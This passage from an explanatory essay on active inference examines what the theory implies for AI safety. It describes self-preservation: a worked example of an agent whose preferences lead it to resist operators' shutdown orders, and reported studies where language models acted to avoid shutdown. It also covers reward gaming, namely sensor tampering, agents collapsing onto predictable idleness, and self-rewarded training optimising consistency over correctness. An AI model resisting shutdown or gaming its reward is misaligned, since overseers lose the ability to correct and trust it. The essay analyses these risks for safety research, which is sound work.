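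An observer who can also choose the loss has even more freedom. The man with the umbrella might put the chance of rain at only 20% but hardly mind carrying the umbrella (a loss of 0.5 instead of 2). Even the inadmissible rule would suit someone who enjoys getting wet and uses an umbrella as a sunshade. Since the negative of a loss can serve as a log preference, all these people can count as agents with a prior and a preferred distribution.

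Many active inference models allow a further adjustment because they give the agent a prior habit of choosing each plan. Suppose someone follows a plan with a *G* of 2 on 70% of occasions, although the alternative has a *G* of 1 and expected free energy alone would favour it. The model can still fit these choices if we give the first plan a habit of 0.864 and the second 0.136. Multiplying each habit by exp(−*G*) and rescaling the results to sum to one gives 70% and 30%.

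The theorem doesn't favour self-evidencing over reward maximisation, because a loss is a reward with its sign reversed. It shows that behaviour alone can't refute either account if theorists may choose the priors and preferences after seeing the behaviour. Theorists used the same freedom when they appealed to priors in the dark-room debate.

### How to make the idea testable

One way to remove that freedom is to fix the priors and preferences before the test. An experimenter could let people learn from hundreds of simulated mornings that it rains on 20% of them, and separately measure how much they would pay to avoid getting wet or carrying an umbrella. If the loss was 10 for getting wet and 2 for carrying the umbrella, the model would predict that people take it only under a grey sky. Someone who always took it would be evidence against that model, unless the experimenter then added a habit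 to make the model fit.

To test self-evidencing against reward, the experimenter would also need a case where the two accounts predict different choices from the same priors and preferences. Both predict the same choice in the umbrella example, but in the café machine example, an agent that matches its preferred distribution would choose an uncertain drink over a certain coffee. Both models should have the same number of adjustable parameters, because a more flexible model may fit the data better just by fitting more of the noise.

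The other way is to test a stated mechanism, as researchers did with cultured neurons and dopamine. A mechanism has consequences that a redescription of behaviour lacks. If movement depends on predicted sensations, for instance, particular nerve fibres must carry those predictions, and an experimenter can check whether they do, whatever prior a theorist assigns to the animal.

The Alignment Forum post *a reply to byrnes on the free energy principle* defends the principle by arguing that scientists test theories mostly by weighing the evidence for different models, not by refuting any one of them. This is a fair account of much scientific practice. But if every model in the comparison assumes active inference, the result can only show which active inference model is best. To test active inference itself, the comparison has to include models that don't assume it.

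A failed model wouldn't refute the principle of self-evidencing, because its defenders could specify another, just as physicists kept the principle of least action when particular theories of force failed. But physicists had a good reason to keep theirs, since they can measure a ball's mass and the strength of gravity once and then predict every throw. Self-evidencing would have a comparable success if researchers could estimate a generative model from a person's behaviour in one task and then use it, without adjustment, to predict what that person does in several others.

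## What does the idea imply for AI systems and their safety?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text by lowering the surprisal of each next token (a word or part of one). If prediction alone could lead a system to make its predictions come true, language models would be a good place to look for this behaviour.

### The loop from output back to input

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue that language models are atypical active inference agents. On their account, training a language model is like perception in a brain, since both improve a generative model by reducing its prediction errors. But the language model's input is unusual, and they compare it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. Predicting such talk would require taking fantasy as seriously as news, which may be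 one reason language models sometimes present false statements as fact.

Kulveit and colleagues also count a model's output as action. Its text appears on web pages, users carry out the plans it writes, and other programs take its answers as input. Some of the results end up in later models' training data. In 2023 this loop was slow and weak, because developers trained a new base model only about once a year and its training data reflected little of what earlier models had done. The loop would become faster and stronger if developers trained on web text that earlier models wrote, fine-tuned models on their conversations with users, or updated a model continuously while people used it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that a model in such a loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions, without anyone intending it.

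Agents that use tools can now observe some of the effects of their actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats tools as the main link between a model's reasoning and its actions in the world. The model writes a command, a program carries it out in a browser or on a desktop, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. An agent that expects its code to pass a test can find out within seconds that the code failed.

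This loop runs within a single task and usually leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The agent's behaviour in the loop depends on how it came to use tools. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into prompting, supervised learning and training with rewards. Training with rewards also closes the longer loop, because it feeds the consequences of actions back into the parameters. But it teaches the agent to earn reward, which is usually given for something other than accurate prediction.

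Training a model to predict its own conversations wouldn't obviously create a drive to fulfil predictions either. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a user replying "thanks", and could raise this to 0.9 by writing a shorter answer. Ordinary training compares the model's predictions with the words in the transcript, and doesn't reward the model for making the reply easier to predict. Developers could add that reward by scoring each answer by the prediction errors that follow it. They could also repeatedly keep whichever model best predicted its own conversations, which would favour models with predictable users. *Predictive Minds* doesn't test its prediction, which depends on some process of this kind.

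### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues also expect a tighter loop to make models better at recognising themselves. Someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could work out which one shows her by waving a hand, but only if she knows that she was the one who waved. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show what goes wrong when a predictor treats its own actions as if somebody else had chosen them.

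In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that has learned from watching the expert can infer, when the expert opens box 1, that the prize is there. Now the model takes the expert's place without knowing where the prize is:

1. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 0.5, so it picks one at random, say box 1.
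2. It adds this choice to its record and predicts what is inside. In its experience the opened box always held the prize, so it is now certain of finding the prize. The correct probability is still 0.5.

The mistake is to apply Bayes' rule to the model's own choice. If the expert opened box 1, the probability that the prize is there would be (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. When the model opens it, the choice gives no information about the prize, so the calculation should omit the factors of 1 and 0. Ortega and colleagues do this by treating the model's action as an intervention, which leaves the model's beliefs about anything before the action unchanged.

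Looking into the box would correct the model at once, but noisy results may not. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model counts its own choice as the expert's, the probability first jumps to 0.60 and then falls to 0.33, so the model is more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model that made this mistake settled mostly on a wrong machine in two runs, while the model that treated its actions as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

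The woman who makes coffee and concludes that her mug holds coffee is not making this mistake, because her action put the coffee there. Ortega and colleagues note that an agent can infer a hidden state from its own choice when the choice causes that state. But suppose she walks to the kitchen without having checked the coffee jar. A friend who assumes that she checked could take her walk as evidence that there is coffee in the jar, but she can't. A self-evidencing agent can therefore learn from what its actions bring about, but it shouldn't treat the action itself as evidence for the beliefs that led to it.

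A language model can make this error because it predicts each new sentence from text that includes its own earlier sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. If developers later train a model on text that includes its own output, it will also relearn its mistakes. The error is small when other observations reveal the hidden facts, so an assistant that can look up the menu has some protection.

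Training can reduce it too. In one method, the model acts and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. The expert must be available during training, because once the model departs from a recorded choice, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues left open how to train a model from recordings alone.

### Models that learn from their own confidence

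*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a self-evidencing language model by training a model on its own confidence. The method, Intuitor, has the model write seven answers to each maths problem. It scores each answer by the model's confidence in it, called "self-certainty", without checking whether the answer is correct. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more probable.

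Self-certainty measures how far the model's prediction for each token is from giving all possible tokens the same probability. With only two possible tokens, it is 0 if their probabilities are equal, 0.51 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. The score is the same whichever token the model favours. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that other confidence measures in this line of work also give higher scores to distributions closer to certainty.

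Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with two other versions of the same learning algorithm, one that used correct answers and one that treated the model's most common answer as correct. The table shows the percentage of problems that a three-billion-parameter model solved after training on maths.

| Source of the reward | Harder maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval) |
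|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Own confidence | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for confident answers produced most of the gain in maths and a larger gain in code, which wasn't part of that training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reinforcing confident answers improves reasoning.

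A model can improve this way because its most common answer is often more accurate than its answers are on average. Suppose it attempts 100 mathematics problems. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, so it averages 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get the 70 right every time and the 30 wrong every time. Its score rises to 70%, though it has learned no new mathematics.

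*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, the probability of its most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that models did well at first but then began to optimise consistency instead of correctness. A model could be perfectly consistent, for example, by giving the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several methods that get their reward from the model itself. All of them eventually collapsed, whatever the settings, and the paper calls this a fundamental limitation.

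Some newer methods hold up better. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward doesn't come directly from the current model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, reward an answer only if several comparisons of its confidence agree, and report that accuracy lasts longer. Much longer training runs would show whether these methods avoid the limit or only delay it.

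These models resemble the agent that kept going to place A because it had gone there before. Each round of training strengthens their habits, which then earn more reward. But their confidence is about what they will write, not about what will happen in the world. They also have a reward signal, which the training program computes from their probabilities. The experiments therefore don't show a drive to fulfil predictions.

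### Does writing about misaligned AI produce it?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If a model predicts that an AI assistant would behave like that, and developers then have it act as an AI assistant, the prediction might be self-fulfilling.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text. They filtered out most writing about AI for one model. For two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Only some of the scenarios matched the synthetic documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

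| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The model trained on the bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so training on text about misaligned AI had not made it harder to correct.

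The good effects may also be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships according to a fictional charter. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13%.

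In conversation, the two versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally. Some models that Baines and colleagues trained with rewards quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the more profitable crew. If these models had been acting to confirm what they said about themselves, their choices should have stayed closer to the charter.

Text about what kind of system a model is can still affect its behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 became misaligned when fine-tuned on self-reports written by a misaligned version of itself. Self-reports from the original version had no similar effect. The self-reports may have worked through hidden patterns in the text rather than their meaning, as in subliminal learning. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and others at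 Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat for reward also misbehaved in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used training documents to break the association between cheating and bad character.

None of these results shows a drive to fulfil predictions. A model that has read about AI systems resisting shutdown, and then picks the option of resisting, is completing a text as it learned to. Evidence of the drive would be a model taking some further action to bring about an event it had predicted. For example, a model that had learned that a company's server usually fails on Fridays might use its tools to crash the server on a Friday when it was running normally. A good test would give a model that opportunity, with no instruction or reward that favoured the crash.

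### Beliefs that engineers can inspect

Some researchers think that agents built on active inference would be safer than today's systems. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence*, Friston and colleagues describe current AI as largely a collection of black boxes. An agent with an explicit generative model would assign probabilities to separate hidden states, so engineers could inspect its beliefs and how certain they were, and trace how it reached a conclusion.

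This would be useful in cases like the dispatcher experiment, where talking to the two models didn't reveal how differently they behaved. If an agent had a preferred distribution, *C*, an engineer could look up the probabilities *C* assigns to following the charter and to making a profit.

Looking up an agent's preferences would help only if the engineer knew what the agent's states stood for. If an agent learns a state that it infers whenever a user smiles, and an engineer labels that state "user satisfied", the agent's preferences will look better than they are. The parts of AXIOM's model that engineers can inspect represent coloured objects in simple games, which are much easier to label than a user's intentions. Friston and colleagues say that explicit states may help to find and measure bias, but that avoiding harm will also take social policy, regulation and ethical norms.

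### Preferences with a limit

A machine rewarded for every paper clip has a reason to keep making them forever. Friston and colleagues would replace the single reward with many preferences of different strengths, which an agent has to satisfy together. An agent that tries to match its outcomes to a preferred distribution, *C*, also has a point at which it can stop. Once they match, its risk is zero, and more resources or control can't lower it further. This is the best argument for expecting such agents to have limited ambitions.

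But the agent may be unable to reach that point if *C* is strict. Suppose *C* gives a probability of 0.9999 to a factory running normally. An agent that can keep the factory running with probability 0.99 has a risk of 0.036. Raising that probability to 0.999 cuts the risk to 0.001, so the agent still has a reason to seek more control over anything that might interrupt the factory.

A badly chosen *C* also fails in the same way as a badly chosen reward. If a cleaning robot's preferences cover only the visible floor, it may push the dirt under a rug. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* notes that most active inference agents can't learn what they should do. The robot therefore probably wouldn't correct this itself.

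In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They expect it to avoid potentially catastrophic risks, for instance in robot-assisted surgery. But they also hold that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of models. If such a reinforcement learning agent were dangerous, the matching active inference agent would be equally dangerous. Because the framework allows both safe and dangerous agents, safety has to come from an agent's particular models and preferences.

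Choosing those preferences is harder than it looks, because an agent may still risk an outcome that has a very small probability in *C*. Suppose the woman in the café has a *C* of 0.8 for coffee, 0.2 for tea and one in a billion for a fire. The drinks machine serves coffee and tea in the same ratio as her preferences, but has a 1% chance of starting a fire. Its risk is 0.15, compared with 0.22 for a sure coffee, so she slightly favours the machine. She would favour the sure coffee only if the probability of a fire in *C* were below about one in a trillion.

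This happens because the logarithm of one in a billion is only about −21, and she multiplies it by a 1% chance. Setting the probability to zero wouldn't help, because every plan with any chance of fire would then have infinite risk, and she couldn't compare those plans. Her designer could give fire a log preference of −1,000, but that is the same task as choosing a penalty for a reward maximiser.

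### Learning what people prefer

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents should learn the preferences of the people around them. It defines a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's generative model, and harm as the negative of this. The agent infers the person's model from what the person observes and does, then acts to keep harm low.

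They illustrate this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. In their version, the agent's preferred distribution assigns exponentially lower probability to greater harm to a human. The agent could then learn to obey people, because disobedience would be unlikely under those people's models and so count as harm.

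The result depends on which of a person's distributions the agent learns. The chess player forecasts that she will lose with probability 0.9, though she wants to win. Under her forecast, losing has a log evidence of −0.11 and winning −2.30, so an agent that maximised her well-being in this sense would make sure she lost. If it used her preferred distribution, which gives winning a probability of 0.9, the two values would swap and it would help her win. The agent therefore has to learn what she prefers rather than what she predicts, and it may not be able to tell the two apart from her choices alone. It could also raise the evidence by changing her model, such as by persuading her to want less.

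Da Costa and colleagues' best answer is that such an agent would have a reason to ask her what she wants. If it thinks she is equally likely to want a lesson or a game, her answer is worth 0.693 nats to it. A reward maximiser that planned properly would ask too, as in the cupboard example.

The proposal acknowledges that an agent that understands people well can use that understanding to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good or override their orders because it thought it knew better. It therefore suggests limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. It also treats how to weigh one person's harm against another's as an ethical and social question, which its mathematics leaves open.

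No one has yet tested this approach on a realistic problem. In January 2024, Friston and colleagues published a timetable that allowed two years for developing systems that could take their users' perspective. Da Costa and colleagues, in a version of their paper recent enough to cite AXIOM, say that no one has yet developed agents that can represent others with different generative models, and that putting Asimov's laws into practice beyond toy examples is a long way off.

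### Predictable instead of good

An agent that values accurate prediction may settle for a world that is easy to predict. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found this in language-model agents playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agents earned a reward of 10 for completing a task. At each step they also predicted features of their next observation, such as their location, and earned a reward if their accuracy improved, up to a total of 0.1 per attempt. By the end of training, they predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

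The cause was the way the learning algorithm compares attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for their predictions. Their scores are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards ten times smaller would give the same scores, so making the bonus smaller didn't help. While the agents were failing at the task, the algorithm mostly trained them to predict.

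All eleven runs that kept both this reward and this division collapsed. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents without the prediction reward. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher who used fairly small models, but such a controlled change is good evidence about the cause.

Defenders of active inference can fairly reply that Wang's agents did not minimise expected free energy. An agent that did, and that strongly preferred finished tasks, would score an unproductive corner badly, however predictable it was. But the experiment shows that a prediction bonus can dominate an agent's behaviour even when it is set at a hundredth of the reward for success.

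An agent could also tamper with its sensors. If a cleaning robot prefers camera images of a clean floor, it could cover the lens with a photograph of one. Designers can guard against this by defining *C* over hidden states, such as whether the floor is clean. A robot that knows it has covered the lens still believes the floor is dirty, so its preference remains unmet. This protection fails if the robot's model doesn't distinguish a photograph from a floor, because the robot will then believe it has finished. Reinforcement learning agents have the same problem when their reward comes from a sensor.

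### Staying switched on

Friston and colleagues say that an intelligent system ought to generate observations consistent with its preferred way of interacting with the world, and so with "its own continued existence". Engineers who took this literally might build an agent that predicted its own survival and acted to make the prediction come true.

Suppose *C* gives a probability of 0.99 to the agent still running tomorrow and, independently, 0.9 to the agent having obeyed its operators. If the operators tell it to shut down, the risk is 4.71 for shutting down and 2.31 for resisting, so the agent favours resisting by 11 to 1. If *C* instead gives obeying a probability of 0.999, the agent favours shutting down by about 10 to 1. If *C* gives running and not running the same probability, the agent has no preference for staying on.

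So an active inference agent need not value its own survival, even if the theory describes everything that persists, including rocks, as gathering evidence for its own existence. A designer can leave survival out of *C*, just as they could leave it out of a reward maximiser's reward.

Leaving out self-preservation may not be enough in either case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so capable agents may come to pursue it whatever their designers specified. Da Costa and colleagues accept a mild version of this. A robot that has to keep people from harm might learn to protect itself, because it can't help anyone once it is gone. On their account, it would do so only when this didn't conflict with protecting or obeying people.

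There is some evidence of self-preservation in current language models, but it doesn't show what causes it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and calls their evidence weakly positive. In one, Lynch and others tested 16 models in crises where they faced shutdown, and some acted to prevent it. But the scenarios made a harmful action the only way for a model to keep its goal, and the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves. The review concludes that researchers can't yet tell self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenarios.

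Neither study tested an agent with an explicit preferred distribution. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment on such an agent by removing any preference for staying on from *C*, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent still resisted shutdown.
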